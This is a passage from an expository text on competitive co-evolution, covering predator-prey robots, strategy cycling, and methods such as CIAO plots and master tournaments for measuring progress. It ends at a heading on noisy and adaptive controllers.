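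Cartlidge and Bullock come closer to such a test, though in rock-paper-scissors. Their second study kept the game but replaced the three percentages with finite-state machines. Each machine has a set of states, each state has a fixed move, and the opponent's last move determines the next state. A mutation could add or remove a state, change its move or redirect a link between states. These mutations tended to have either no effect on a player's behaviour or a very large one.

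In the first study, the populations adjusted smoothly to each other, but with finite-state machines they went through periods of no change separated by rapid switches. At generation 23, for example, the best player in one population used rock while the best in the other used paper. The losing population did not find scissors, which beats paper, until generation 37.

This is good evidence that the way a genotype encodes behaviour can determine whether change is gradual or sudden. The comparison is imperfect, because the second study also had slightly larger populations and weaker selection, and the detailed results for each encoding come from one representative run. A robot's neural network lies somewhere between the two encodings. Its connection strengths can change by small amounts, like the percentages, but its behaviour may jump, like that of a finite-state machine.

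### Long waits and hidden changes

Genotypes may keep changing during a long period without visible change. Mutations that do not affect fitness, called neutral mutations, can accumulate because selection does not remove them. One further mutation may then produce a new behaviour that it would not have produced in an earlier genotype.

Erik van Nimwegen and James Crutchfield, partly with Melanie Mitchell, developed a mathematical theory of this process. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen call it epochal evolution in *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity*. In their account, the distribution of fitness in the population stays roughly constant during an epoch, while individuals spread randomly through genotypes of equal fitness. The epoch ends when an individual finds a "portal", a genotype that gives access to a region of higher fitness.

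Population size helps explain why this looks like a jump. In a population of 100, the share of individuals with some trait can change only in steps of 1%. Suppose mutation produces the better genotype in an average of 0.05% of offspring. An infinite population would contain a small and growing share of such individuals from the first generation, but in a population of 100 the first one would take about 20 generations to appear, on average. *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search*, also by van Nimwegen and Crutchfield, attributes the long periods of stasis to this effect. A fitter genotype may also disappear before it has spread, in which case the best score in the population rises briefly and falls back.

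Stasis followed by bursts of change is common in evolving systems. *Adaptive evolution on neutral networks* lists examples from fossils, laboratory bacteria, RNA structures and self-copying computer programs. The theory of epochal evolution can explain why a population stays the same for a long time and then changes quickly, but not why it returns to a strategy it had given up. This is because the theory assumes a fixed fitness function, under which each new epoch improves on the last.

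The role of neutral change in the robots is uncertain. The mutation rate was high, so many mutations must have left the strategy intact, or no strategy could have lasted. But neutral mutations should make the champions' genotypes diverge slowly while behaviour is stable, and Floreano and Nolfi rarely found gradual genetic change.

Co-evolution can also cause neutral drift in a way that a fixed task does not. If every prey beats every predator, all the predators score zero and all the prey score one. Selection then has no differences to act on in either population, which is called disengagement. Cartlidge and Bullock give the hypothetical example of evaders that discover a hiding place where no current pursuer can find them. Both populations then drift until a mutation produces a pursuer that can find a hidden evader, or an evader that hides badly.

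Something very close to this happened in the study with finite-state machines. By generation 48, all players in one population used scissors and all players in the other used rock. The scissors population then switched to rock, although paper would have won. Because it had been losing to every opponent, even a draw was an advantage, and the mutation for rock happened to come first.

### Why the cycles are irregular

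If a shift has to wait for a rare mutation, its timing will vary. Cartlidge and Bullock define cycling as repeatedly entering the same or similar states in the same or similar order. A cycle is regular if every round takes the same amount of time. They argue that irregular cycles should be much more common, because the time needed to find the next useful mutation and the length of any neutral drift or disengagement both depend on chance.

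In the study with finite-state machines, the order of events was more predictable than their timing. Whenever the best player in population B mainly used rock, the best player in population A went on to use paper. But on two of eight occasions, population A came to use paper without population B's best player mainly using rock first.

The prey in the best robot run started running at generations 21, 58 and 98. The intervals of 37 and 40 generations are similar, but two intervals are too few to tell whether the timing is regular. The predators started lying in wait at generations 10 and 57, which gives only one interval.

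Repeated behaviour alone does not prove that a population is cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock ran the finite-state machines a third time without selection, so that all players had the same chance of reproducing. The populations still sometimes returned to earlier strategies, but in no consistent order, and one population's behaviour did not help to predict the other's. By contrast, most of the robots' shifts make sense as responses to their opponents.

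### Parallels in living populations

Male side-blotched lizards, which come in three throat colours, are the best-known example of a strategic circle in nature. Orange males are aggressive, hold large territories and overpower blue males. Blue males guard their mates and keep out yellow males. Yellow males sneak into orange males' territories and mate with the females there. According to Cartlidge and Bullock's review, Sinervo and Lively found in 1996 that the proportions of the three types oscillated over six years, and that each type could spread when it was rare.

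The lizards and the robots both have strategies that beat one another in a circle. A shift among the lizards only requires a rare type to become more common, but a robot population that has lost a strategy must first rediscover it by mutation.

Cartlidge and Bullock repeated a simulation by Kerr and colleagues in which three strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* compete on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. One strain produces a toxin, another is sensitive to it and a third is resistant. When the program selects a cell for updating, a toxic bacterium dies with probability 1/3, a resistant one with probability 10/32 and a sensitive one with probability 1/4, which rises to 1 as the share of toxic neighbours increases. Sensitive bacteria therefore displace resistant ones, resistant bacteria displace toxic ones, and toxic bacteria displace sensitive ones.

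In any small part of the grid, the strains replaced one another at fairly regular intervals, while their overall numbers stayed roughly constant. Cartlidge and Bullock attribute this regularity to all three strains always being present somewhere. The model had no mutation and needed none, so there was no delay while the next strategy evolved.

Another biological pattern combines slow change with a sudden reversal. Suppose predators benefit from being big enough to swallow their prey, and prey benefit from being too big to swallow, but being large also has disadvantages. Both may then gradually evolve to be larger until, for one side, the disadvantages of further growth outweigh the benefits. The losing side's size then harms it without helping it, so selection quickly makes it smaller again. If both sides return to their original sizes, the cycle may repeat. The biologist John Maynard Smith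 called such cycles "sawtooth" oscillations.

*Anolis* lizards on Caribbean islands may show a version of this, according to a hypothesis Roughgarden proposed in 1983. On islands with a single species, the females are about 50 mm long and the males about 60 mm. If a larger species invades, both species become smaller, the original one dies out, and the invader ends up at the usual size for a lone species. The sudden step is the arrival of a different species. Cartlidge and Bullock point out that the same cycle within one species would require an implausibly large mutant. In a robot's controller, a jump of comparable size may need only a few changed bits.

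Biologists who study hosts and parasites distinguish arms races from fluctuating selection, in which types become common and rare in turn. Gandon, Buckling and colleagues show in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space* how to tell the two apart by testing parasites against hosts from the past, present and future. In an arms race, a parasite does best against past hosts and worst against future ones. Under fluctuating selection, its success rises and falls as the time between the parasite and host samples increases.

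They model the simplest fluctuating case with two types of host and two types of parasite. The frequencies of one host type and of the parasite type that infects it follow two waves,

h(t) = 1/2 + A sin(Bt)  
p(t) = 1/2 + A′ sin(Bt − C)

where A and A′ are the sizes of the swings, B sets their speed and C is the parasite's delay. If one takes parasites from D time steps after the hosts, their average success is

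W = 1/2 + AA′ cos(C − BD)

when each sample comes from a single moment. This is itself a wave, so a parasite may do well against the hosts of its own time and badly against those of half a cycle earlier or later. Over short intervals, however, the result looks just like an arms race.

Both patterns occur in real organisms. Viruses that infect the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* were better at infecting past hosts than future ones, which suggests an arms race. Biologists also revived dormant stages of water fleas and their bacterial parasites from about 30 years of pond sediment. These parasites were best at infecting hosts from their own time, which is incompatible with a simple arms race and suggests fluctuating selection. The sediment cannot show how abrupt the changes were, because each sample pools several generations, and pooling flattens the waves in the model.

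Gandon and colleagues also suggest that an arms race may turn into fluctuating selection. The first mutations to spread may help in nearly all conditions, but once these are used up, further gains against one type of opponent may reduce performance against another. Nolfi and Floreano explain the prey's behaviour in a similar way. The prey's short-range sensors and two blind sides limited how far it could improve a given strategy. Once the predators had found an effective answer to that strategy, the prey could keep up only by switching to the other.

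## Why the fitness function neither foretells nor reveals a shift

Nolfi and Floreano scored their prey 1 for an escape and 0 for a capture in every generation. This rule is simple, but it leaves the choice of strategy open, so we can't work out from it alone what the prey will do. Scores can also stay level while strategies change, so they may not reveal a shift.

### Why the score does not settle the strategy

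The case against predicting a strategy from the fitness function rests on four premises:

1. The function scores the outcome of a contest, however the robots reached it.
2. Several strategies can produce the same outcome. Prey that hide and prey that run all score 1 if they escape.
3. Which strategy produces the best outcomes depends on the opponents, the robots' sensors and motors, the arena, and the mutations available to the current controllers.
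4. The function contains no information about any of these.

If all four are true, one cannot tell from the function alone which strategy will prevail, or when another will replace it.

The argument depends mainly on the third premise, which one can check by changing the conditions but not the fitness function. If the prey were half as fast as the predator instead of twice as fast, running would usually fail. Prey with a camera, which Nolfi and Floreano tried in another experiment, could see a waiting predator from much farther away than prey with infrared sensors alone. Changes like these can alter which strategy is best.

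The fitness function does narrow the possibilities. For example, prey that drive straight at the predator are unlikely to prevail. In a very simple game, the score and the rules may be enough to identify the best strategy, as they were in Reynolds's game of tag. A complete simulation program, including its random numbers, determines everything that happens in a run, but for robots like these, the practical way to find out what will happen is to run the program.

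### When, which and what

An observer may fail to foresee when a known strategy will return, which known strategy will come next, or that a strategy nobody had listed will appear. Some of these failures are easier to avoid than others.

The timing of a shift depends on rare mutations, so even an observer who knew exactly how likely they were to appear and spread could not say when the shift would happen. Suppose the prey would do better if they returned to running, and in each generation there is a 5% chance that a good enough runner appears and spreads. The average wait is 20 generations, but about one wait in ten ends within two generations and one in ten lasts more than 45.

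The order in which known strategies appear is often easier to predict. If the predators chase, running is the better of the prey's two main strategies, so we would expect the prey to run next. This prediction can still be wrong, because the best response may not appear first. In Cartlidge and Bullock's simulation, scissors players who were losing to rock switched to rock, which only drew, although paper would have won.

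A strategy that nobody has listed is the hardest to foresee. Nolfi and Pagliuca describe a generally effective predator with an unexpected weakness. One prey moved back and forth in a way that made this predator spin harmlessly on the spot. Another prey circled a different predator anticlockwise, which kept triggering the same avoidable attack. The fitness function measured only how long the prey survived, so nobody could have inferred either trick from it.

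The illustrative odds for hiding and running show how a full table of which strategy beats which would make the order predictable, apart from accidents like the one with rock. But researchers can fill in such a table only after they have found the strategies, and Nolfi and Floreano found theirs by watching evolved champions. A table that didn't depend on finding the strategies first would need to cover every possible controller. With 256 bits for a predator and 176 for a prey, there are 2⁴³², or about 10¹³⁰, possible pairs.

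The objection does show that prediction gets easier as a run goes on. Before the run, an observer had no list of strategies to choose from. By generation 60 of the best run, someone who had watched both sides could reasonably expect the prey to once more give up running and later return to it. They would mainly be unsure when this would happen, and also whether something new would appear.

### Prey that ignored the predator

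The fitness score may fail to predict behaviour even when the opponent never changes how it hunts. In *Boids of a Feather Flock Together*, van Haren, Hoogen and Pattavina (2026) studied how prey escape by evolving flocks of 100 simulated prey against predators with fixed hunting rules. Six tendencies steered each prey. Three were responses to its neighbours, which were to match their direction, move towards them and keep a distance. The other three were ways to escape, which were to turn at right angles, move directly away and wiggle.

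Evolution set the weight of each tendency, from 0 to 1. All prey in a simulation shared the same six weights, and the fitness of those weights was the number of prey still alive at the end. Each generation had 30 simulations with different weights. The researchers ran 30 generations and repeated this five times for each of four hunting rules.

One rule made the predator attack the nearest prey it could see. At first fewer than half the prey survived. Fitness then rose for about ten generations and levelled off at no more than 60 survivors. In three of the five trials, the fittest prey cruised straight ahead in their starting formation without reacting to the predator, which ate them one by one until the time ran out. Someone who saw only the fitness curve might guess instead that the prey had learnt to get out of the way.

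Van Haren and colleagues attribute this to two details of the simulation. The prey started evenly spaced, and the predator could eat several at once if they were close together. Groups that kept this spacing therefore lost only one member at a time. Groups that reacted sometimes did better, but sometimes bunched up and lost several members at once. Since the predator was faster and every simulation lasted for a fixed time, doing nothing gave a reliable result.

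The explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the behaviour and did not test it separately. Every simulation began with the same positions and directions, so starting the prey in random positions would show whether the strategy depends on the even spacing. It is also unclear whether the strategy would have lasted beyond 30 generations.

Before the experiment, van Haren and colleagues correctly predicted that survival would be lowest against this hunting rule, but their hypotheses did not mention prey that ignore the predator. They could roughly predict the prey's survival without predicting its behaviour.

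The results also show that a fitness curve reveals little about behaviour. The five trials for each hunting rule had similar fitness curves, though many of the evolved weights differed. Several combinations of weights produced much the same flocking. But the fittest prey ended up ignoring the nearest-prey predator in only three of its five trials, and an observer could not have picked out those three from the curves. The experiment does not show a strategy shift, because the researchers do not report one established behaviour replacing another.

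### Why a fitness curve can mislead

Fitness curves have a further problem when populations compete. In the robot contests, the predator's and prey's scores always add up to 1. If every predator meets every prey, the two population averages also add up to 1, so they cannot both rise even if both sides improve. Suppose predators catch half of their current prey at generation 10 and again at generation 50. The curve is flat, but the later predators might catch 90% of the prey from generation 10, or only 10% if they have specialised in a different kind of prey.

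A rising curve can be just as misleading. When the predators on the physical robots lost their ability to avoid walls, the prey's results improved without the prey needing any new skill. Cartlidge and Bullock call plots of relative fitness over time "effectively meaningless", because each generation faces different opponents. This is a little too strong, since a sharp drop may show where to look, but the curve cannot show what happened there.

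The remedy is to keep one side constant. Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, state that two results in any table of contests between generations are comparable only if they share an agent or an opponent. To find out whether the predators have improved, one therefore tests early and late predators on the same prey.

The answer depends on which prey one chooses. Following Thomas Miconi, Nolfi and Pagliuca distinguish three kinds of progress and suggest a test for each:

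| Kind of progress | Improvement against | Test opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Current opponents | Champions of the last few generations |
| Historical | Past opponents | Champions of all earlier generations |
| Global | All possible opponents | Champions of separate runs |

Selection directly rewards only success against the opponents that the agents meet. In the 1998 experiment, these were the champions of the last ten generations, so selection favoured local progress. Simione and Nolfi (2019) point out that even prolonged progress against competitors need not be global. Nobody can test an agent against all possible opponents, so every measure of global progress is an estimate from a sample.

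### Two histories with the same fitness curve

A small invented example shows how the tests work. Suppose an observer saves the champions of generations 10, 20, 30 and 40 and lets every predator meet every prey. A 1 means that the predator catches the prey, and a 0 means that the prey escapes. In an arms race, the results might look like this:

| | Prey 10 | Prey 20 | Prey 30 | Prey 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
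| Predator 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predator 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Predator 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Predator 40 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the populations cycle, they might look like this instead:

| | Prey 10 (hides) | Prey 20 (runs) | Prey 30 (hides) | Prey 40 (runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator 10 (chases) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Predator 20 (waits) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Predator 30 (chases) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
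| Predator 40 (waits) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

During evolution, champions meet opponents of about their own generation, and these results lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The diagonal is 1, 1, 1, 1 in both tables because in each sampled generation the predators have just evolved a way to beat the prey. A fitness curve drawn from these four generations would be the same flat line for both runs.

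The two runs differ in their columns, each of which holds the prey constant. In the arms race, results down a column can change only from 0 to 1. From generation 10 to 40, successive predators catch one, two, three and four of the four prey, and successive prey escape none, one, two and three of the predators. In the cycling run, results alternate down each column, and every predator catches exactly two prey.

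Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced the CIAO plot ("Current Individual versus Ancestral Opponents"), which uses part of such a table. It shows how each champion scores against the opposing champions of its own and all earlier generations. For the predators, these scores are on the table's diagonal and everywhere below it. In the arms race they are all 1. In the cycling run the diagonal is all 1s, the line below it is all 0s, the next is all 1s and the last is a single 0. Each champion beats its current opponents, loses to those of half a cycle ago and beats those of a full cycle ago. With many generations, and scores drawn as shades of grey, these lines become diagonal stripes.

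The master tournament fills in the whole table, so champions also face opponents from later generations. Nolfi and Pagliuca count success against these future opponents as a sign of global progress if later champions have more of it than earlier ones. Without this condition, the cycling run could be mistaken for progress, since the predator of generation 10 catches the prey of generation 30 only because that prey has returned to hiding.

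Nolfi and Floreano summarised each row of their tables as a single score. Bader-Natal and Pollack object that averaging the results for each generation makes most trends harder to see, including cycling. In the example, every predator in the cycling run has a total of 2, which would also fit a population that had never changed.

Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen proposed a method that needs less computation, the dominance tournament. It keeps a list of dominant strategies that starts with the first champion. Miconi and Channon explain in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* that with two populations, a later champion joins its side's list only if it defeats every dominant strategy already found on the other side. All eight champions qualify in the arms race above, but no predator after the first qualifies in the cycling run. The waiting predators lose to the prey of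 generation 10, and the chasing predator of generation 30 loses to the prey of generation 20.

This version has the flaw that it can list the same prey strategy twice. The running prey of generation 20 qualifies because it escapes from the only dominant predator, the chaser of generation 10. The running prey of generation 40 also qualifies, although it repeats the same strategy. Miconi and Channon criticise the method more generally for discarding much information, and question how precisely it captures the course of a run. The method is also poor at finding strategy shifts, because a champion that replaces the prevailing strategy without defeating every dominant opponent is not added to the list.

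### Tartan patterns

Tables from real experiments are much harder to read. Of the 22 CIAO plots that Cartlidge and Bullock found in the literature, eight showed smooth progress, four were roughly uniform, and ten had an irregular "tartan" pattern of lines and rectangles. None had the regular diagonal stripes that Cliff and Miller had expected from cycling.

Long periods of stability separated by sudden changes produce such rectangles. Suppose the champions of two populations both play rock from generation 50, the first population switches to paper at generation 55, and the second switches to scissors at generation 60. All contests between champions that play rock end in a draw, so the plot contains a uniform block of five generations by ten. The edges of a block mark the generations in which a champion's results changed, and these may be strategy shifts.

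However, a tartan pattern does not show that the shifts form a cycle. Cartlidge and Bullock obtained tartan patterns both from finite-state machines that cycled irregularly and from the same machines when they reproduced at random. They also blurred the images and traced the edges between light and dark areas, which brought out clear stripes when the cycle was regular but did not reliably distinguish an irregular cycle from random drift.

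A record of the best players' moves did separate them, because the moves followed a consistent order only under selection. A researcher can keep the same kind of record for robots by noting each generation in which the prey run or the predators wait.

Cartlidge and Bullock note that researchers have sometimes treated tartan plots as evidence of cycling, and they cite Nolfi and Floreano's work as an example. The table of contests from that experiment would be weak evidence alone, but the case for cycling in the robots is stronger because Nolfi and Floreano also watched the champions and saw the same recognisable strategies return.

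### How a good champion disappears

Miconi and Channon used the master tournament to find out why a population loses abilities. They evolved two populations of simulated creatures, built from jointed blocks, that competed for a cube. A creature's score depended on how much closer it was to the cube than its opponent at the end of the contest. In each generation, every creature faced only the other population's current champion.

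A full tournament over 500 generations would have taken 250,000 pairings, so Miconi and Channon used only every tenth champion, which reduced the number to 2,500. This sampling hides changes that last only a few generations but still shows the long-term pattern.

In such a table, a population has lost an ability wherever a later champion loses to an opponent that an earlier one beat. In the cycling example above, this happens each time a 1 changes to a 0 down a column. Miconi and Channon also compared whole rows and columns. Two champions that beat and lose to the same opponents probably behave similarly, while a sudden difference in results suggests a new type. An observer can therefore look for strategy shifts without classifying behaviour by eye.

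In one of their runs, one population had a champion at about generation 110 that could defeat every sampled champion from the other population, including later ones. Ten generations later, it had been replaced by a creature that got closer to the cube against the current opponent. The other population then evolved a way to beat this specialised creature and took the lead, although the champion of generation 110 would have beaten the new opponents too. The replacement had scored higher because fitness was measured only against the other population's current champion.

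In another run, the loss began with a new type of champion on the opposing side. None of the creatures facing it could win, so the one that lost by the smallest margin became their champion. This creature did badly against a wide range of other opponents. Miconi and Channon call this "confusion", but attribute the loss at generation 110 to over-specialisation. In both cases, selection favoured the best available creature for the current contest, and the population became worse at others.

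### Opponents from separate runs

Even a perfect record in one run may mean only that the opposing population was weak. To check this, Miconi and Channon tested each champion from the two runs they had analysed against the opposing champions from both runs, so each champion met 150 opponents.

The two best champions defeated almost all of the larger group, and both had also defeated every opponent in their own run. But several other champions from the same population had equally perfect records in their own run and did much worse against the larger group. The comparison between populations was just as surprising. A population in which no champion had beaten all its own opponents did much better against the larger group than a population that had such champions, which no analysis of a single run could have revealed.

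Nolfi and Pagliuca use a similar cross-test to compare methods of evolution. They run each method ten times and choose one champion predator and one champion prey from each run. They then compare how the champions perform against opponents from their own method and against opponents from another. If predators do well against prey from their own method but badly against prey from another, at least part of their success is specific to their own method's prey.

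An agent with a good average in such a test can still do badly against particular opponents. The predator that one prey could send into a harmless spin was generally effective, so its average would have given little warning of the problem. An observer interested in unexpected behaviour needs to look at the individual pairings as well as the average.

### Whether the jumps are real

All-or-nothing scoring may make some shifts look more sudden than they were. For example, a predator might miss its prey by 4 cm, 3 cm, 2 cm and 1 cm in four successive generations, then touch it in the fifth. Its movement would improve steadily, but its scores would be 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1.

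A score based on the time to contact does not remove this problem, because a predator that narrowly misses and never gets another chance still scores 0. Seeing the gradual improvement would require a measure that changes smoothly, such as the closest distance between the robots.

However, scoring alone cannot explain the shifts in the robot experiments. Floreano and Nolfi also found abrupt changes between champions when they compared genotypes, without using the scores. The prey champions fell into two groups by average speed and distance from the opponent, which are smooth measures of behaviour. The predators formed a continuum on the same measures, so there is more reason to suspect that scoring produced their apparent shifts.

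Recording only the champion of each generation can also make a gradual shift look sudden. Suppose hiders gradually replace runners in a population of prey, with their share rising by five percentage points per generation, from 5% to 95% over 18 generations. Each champion is a single individual, either a runner or a hider, so a list of champions may change from runner to hider between one generation and the next even though the population changed slowly. If the two types are closely matched, the list may also switch back and forth several times.

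In rock-paper-scissors, Cartlidge and Bullock compared the champions with the average of each population. When genotypes contained percentages, the averages followed the champions with a slight delay. With finite-state machines, the populations also stayed the same for long periods and then changed rapidly. In both cases, looking only at the champions did not make the changes seem more sudden than they were. This makes it more likely that the robots' jumps were also real, but it does not show how long a shift took to spread through a robot population.

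Bader-Natal and Pollack argue that looking only at champions has two disadvantages. The choice of champion depends on the definition of "best", and different definitions may produce different results. An observer also learns little about the rest of the population from its champions, and so may miss common failures such as disengagement. They instead test every individual of each generation against every opponent of every generation and enter the average result in the table.

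To measure the direction of change, they compare the newest generation with the oldest one on record. Let E(i, k) be the average result of all predators of generation i against all prey of generation k, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If o is the oldest generation, Bader-Natal and Pollack's definition of the predators' performance in generation i amounts to

P(i) = mean over all k of sign[E(i, k) − E(o, k)]

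The sign is 1 if the newer predators do better against the prey of generation k, −1 if they do worse and 0 if there is no difference. A value near 1 means the newer predators have improved against almost all recorded prey. The same calculation gives a value for the prey, and the two values are then averaged.

The two example tables show the difference, assuming each champion represents a whole population of identical agents. In the arms race, the predators of generation 40 do as well as those of generation 10 against the oldest prey and better against the other three, so their performance is (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. In the cycling run, they do worse against two kinds of prey and better against two, so their performance is 0.

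For 100 generations with 100 predators and 100 prey, testing every predator against every prey from all generations takes 100 million contests. A simple analysis of champions takes about 30,000, including those needed to choose the champions. Using only every tenth generation reduces the 100 million to one million. Another option is to keep only recent generations on record, but then the result depends on how many are kept. If the record is much shorter than a cycle, the newest generation may look better than the oldest only because the cycle is not yet complete.

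Bader-Natal and Pollack tested the measure mainly on number games, where they could compare it with an outside standard, and it tracked that standard closely. It distinguished an arms race from cycling and from disengagement. But it measures the direction of progress and does not identify the strategies. To find when a shift occurred in the robots, one would also have to classify all the prey in each generation as hiders or runners and plot the share of each. A measure such as average speed could automate this classification.

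### Behaviour that changes without becoming more complex

Some researchers look for the effects of co-evolution in the complexity of behaviour instead of in the scores. If each side had to outdo the other, both should become more sophisticated. *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (Wagner, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) shows that this measure can also miss important changes.

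The researchers used Avida, a system in which small computer programs live on a grid, gather food and copy themselves with mutations. Avida has no explicit fitness function. A program has more descendants if it survives and collects enough food to reproduce. Predators arose when mutations gave some programs an instruction to attack others. The researchers ran 30 populations with predators and 30 without, each for about 19,500 prey generations. They measured behavioural complexity as the share of a program's actions that relied on information from its sensors.

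To measure how well the prey avoided predators, Wagner and colleagues took predators from the middle of each run and put them with prey from different times in the same run. The average attack rate fell steadily, from 0.937 with the earliest prey in the test to 0.636 with the latest. Because the predators stayed the same, the fall reflects a change in the prey. During the second quarter of the runs, the prey got better at avoiding predators even though their use of sensory information hardly changed.

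Wagner and colleagues call this a strategy chase, in which populations move between behaviours that are similarly complex but differ in how well they work against the current opponents. A prey animal that zigzags may be no more sophisticated than one that stops suddenly, but one of them may be safer from a given predator. The movement data support this. On a plot of how often prey moved and turned, prey with predators travelled a median distance of 11,222 steps, against 6,399 for prey without predators. In 27 of the 30 populations with predators, the prey eventually settled in a region of frequent movement that prey without predators never reached.

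Complexity did increase over the whole experiment. By the end, prey with predators relied on sensory information for about 9.4% of their actions, compared with 5.0% for prey without predators. Strategy chases therefore occurred alongside a longer rise in complexity. They may not be strategy shifts, because the steady fall in attack rates is an average over 30 populations. Individual populations may have changed in sudden steps at different times, or gradually throughout.

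## Agents that switch strategy within one lifetime

A robot may seem to change strategy although its genotype has stayed the same. Its controller may be conditional, producing different behaviour in different circumstances. It may be erratic, making the robot's movements random enough to be hard to predict. Or it may be adaptive, with connections that change during the contest.

An observer could tell these apart by feeding a controller the same sensor readings twice:

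| Controller | Response to the repeated readings |
|---|---|
| Conditional | The same movements both times |
| Erratic | Movements that differ at random |
| Adaptive | Movements that may differ because of what happened in between |

The readings would have to cover more than one moment, because the robots' networks also receive their own previous outputs, which gives them a very short memory.

### Fixed controllers with two behaviours

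The hybrid prey in the 1998 experiment had conditional controllers: they circled until their infrared sensors detected the predator, then sped off. Nolfi and Floreano point out that this strategy could in principle work against both predators that chase and predators that lie in wait, but the prey sometimes detected the predator too late, especially when it came from one of their blind sides.

A network with fixed connections can do this because its output depends on what the sensors register. Suppose s is the sum of a unit's weighted signals, adjusted by its threshold, and the speed of its wheel in mm per second is

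v = 160 × [2/(1 + e^(−s)) − 1]

These invented values of s produce both behaviours:

| | Left wheel | Right wheel | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predator detected (s = 1.0 and 0.2) | 74 mm/s | 16 mm/s | Slow, tight circle |
| Predator detected (s = 4.0 and 3.2) | 154 mm/s | 147 mm/s | Fast and nearly straight |

The sensor signals add 3 to both sums, and nothing else changes.

Nolfi and Floreano found a more successful conditional prey when they changed the sensors. They removed the predator's camera, put a small lamp on top of each robot and let both robots use eight light sensors, which roughly indicated the other robot's direction and distance. The arena was 60 cm wide and contained 13 cylindrical obstacles. Most of the prey that evolved there waited until the predator was about 100 mm away before starting to flee.

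At its top speed of 80 mm per second, the predator needs 1.25 seconds to cover that distance. Infrared sensors with a range of 40 mm would give the prey half a second of warning at most. Waiting also kept the prey from driving fast into a predator that was still far away. Running prey had lost that way to predators that lay in wait.

Nolfi and Floreano took the best of these prey from each of ten runs, kept it unchanged and tried to evolve a predator against it from scratch. In eight of the ten attempts, even the best predators caught the prey less than 15% of the time. The early predators almost never made a catch, so selection had hardly any differences to act on. But predators that had evolved together with the prey caught them at least 25% of the time in nine of the ten runs, so the prey did have weaknesses.

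### Why it can pay to be erratic

An animal that always flees in the best direction is easy to anticipate. Miller and Cliff take this argument from the biologists Driver and Humphries, who collected examples of protean (unpredictable) behaviour from hundreds of species. If a rabbit always took the shortest escape route, a fox could learn or evolve to head it off. Predators that can predict movement therefore select for prey that are hard to predict, and these prey in turn select for predators that predict better.

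Animals are usually erratic only in some respects and at some times. A fleeing animal may change direction unpredictably while keeping its balance and avoiding obstacles. Miller and Cliff describe a typical sequence in which prey flee straight from a distant predator, zigzag when it gains on them, and convulse if it catches them. Laboratory rats may convulse when someone jangles keys nearby, but they run to a hiding place instead if their cage has one. In these cases, a conditional rule determines when the animal becomes erratic.

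Game theory supports the argument. With the illustrative odds used earlier for the robots, chasing and lying in wait work equally well when 60% of the prey population runs and the rest hides. A single prey can get the same protection by choosing at random before each contest, running with probability 0.6 and hiding otherwise.

Even a predator that knows these probabilities can't reduce the prey's chance of escape below 0.6. The predator could reduce that chance to 0.3 by chasing if the prey always hid, or to 0.4 by waiting if the prey always ran.

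The advantage of erratic movement depends on the predator not knowing what the prey will do next. In Koza's simple pursuit game, where each player knew exactly where the other was, the evader did best by running directly away from the pursuer. Miller and Cliff add that game theorists usually assume instant decisions, but real animals and robots need time to process what they sense. Erratic movement may therefore help even against an opponent that can see everything. They also cite studies of simulated air combat in which randomised strategies did much better than any previously known guidance rule, for both pursuers and evaders.

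A population can be unpredictable even if each of its members is predictable. If some prey always turned left and others always turned right, a predator that met a new one each time could not tell which way it would go. *The Red Tooth Hypothesis* (2009) proposes that the interaction between predators that learn and prey that evolve may help to maintain sexual reproduction in many animals. Repeated tests of one individual would reveal an erratic controller, but not differences between individuals.

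### Robots that could evolve noise or learning

Floreano and colleagues tested both erratic and adaptive controllers in simulation. They kept the networks and the length of the genotype the same and changed only what the bits meant. The first of each connection's five bits still set its sign, but the other four differed:

| Controller | Two bits | Two more bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Strength | Strength |
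| Noisy | Strength | Amount of noise |
| Adaptive | Learning rule | Learning rate |

In a noisy controller, the program added a new random number to each connection's strength at every update. Strengths ran from 0 to 1, and evolution could set the largest possible change to 0, 0.337, 0.667 or 1. If the noise was harmful, a population could therefore remove it by evolving the 0 setting.

An adaptive controller's connection strengths began at random values rather than being set by its genotype. They changed at every update according to a Hebbian rule, which adjusts a connection based on the activity at its two ends. Evolution selected among four such rules. One only strengthened a connection, whenever both ends were active. Two others could also weaken it when one end was active and the other was not, differing in which end had to be active. The last strengthened a connection when activity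 at both ends was similar and otherwise weakened it. Offspring inherited the rules but not the strengths their parent had acquired.

For each type of controller, Floreano and colleagues ran six simulations of 100 generations, with the same type on both sides. They then counted the generations in which the predators had the higher fitness and subtracted those in which the prey did. The result could range from −100, if the prey were always ahead, to 100, if the predators were. Floreano and Nolfi give these averages:

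| Controllers on both sides | Predators' lead |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 16.67 |
| Noisy | 11.66 |
| Adaptive | 72 |

The first two results varied so much from run to run that the difference between them is not significant. The third is significantly higher than both.

### Erratic prey

When the controllers were noisy, the prey evolved more noise than the predators in five of the six runs, and about as much in the other. The prey kept changing direction but still avoided obstacles, while the predators moved more predictably and were fairly good at keeping the prey in view. This fits the protean argument that prey benefit from being unpredictable and predators need accurate control.

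However, the prey did not clearly do better than prey with fixed controllers. The predators' lead fell by only about 5 points, which could easily be due to chance. Selection also may not have favoured noise in the prey, even though they had more of it than the predators. Selection may instead have removed noise from the predators, which had to aim, and left it in the prey. One could check this by comparing the prey with a population that reproduces at random. If selection favours noise, the prey should have more of it.

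The noise had a clearer effect on the course of evolution. The large swings in fitness seen with fixed controllers disappeared in all but one run, and Floreano and Nolfi saw no noticeable change in behaviour after generation 20. They explain that each prey's movement varied so much within its lifetime that only a fairly general way of hunting could succeed.

### Predators that adjusted during a contest

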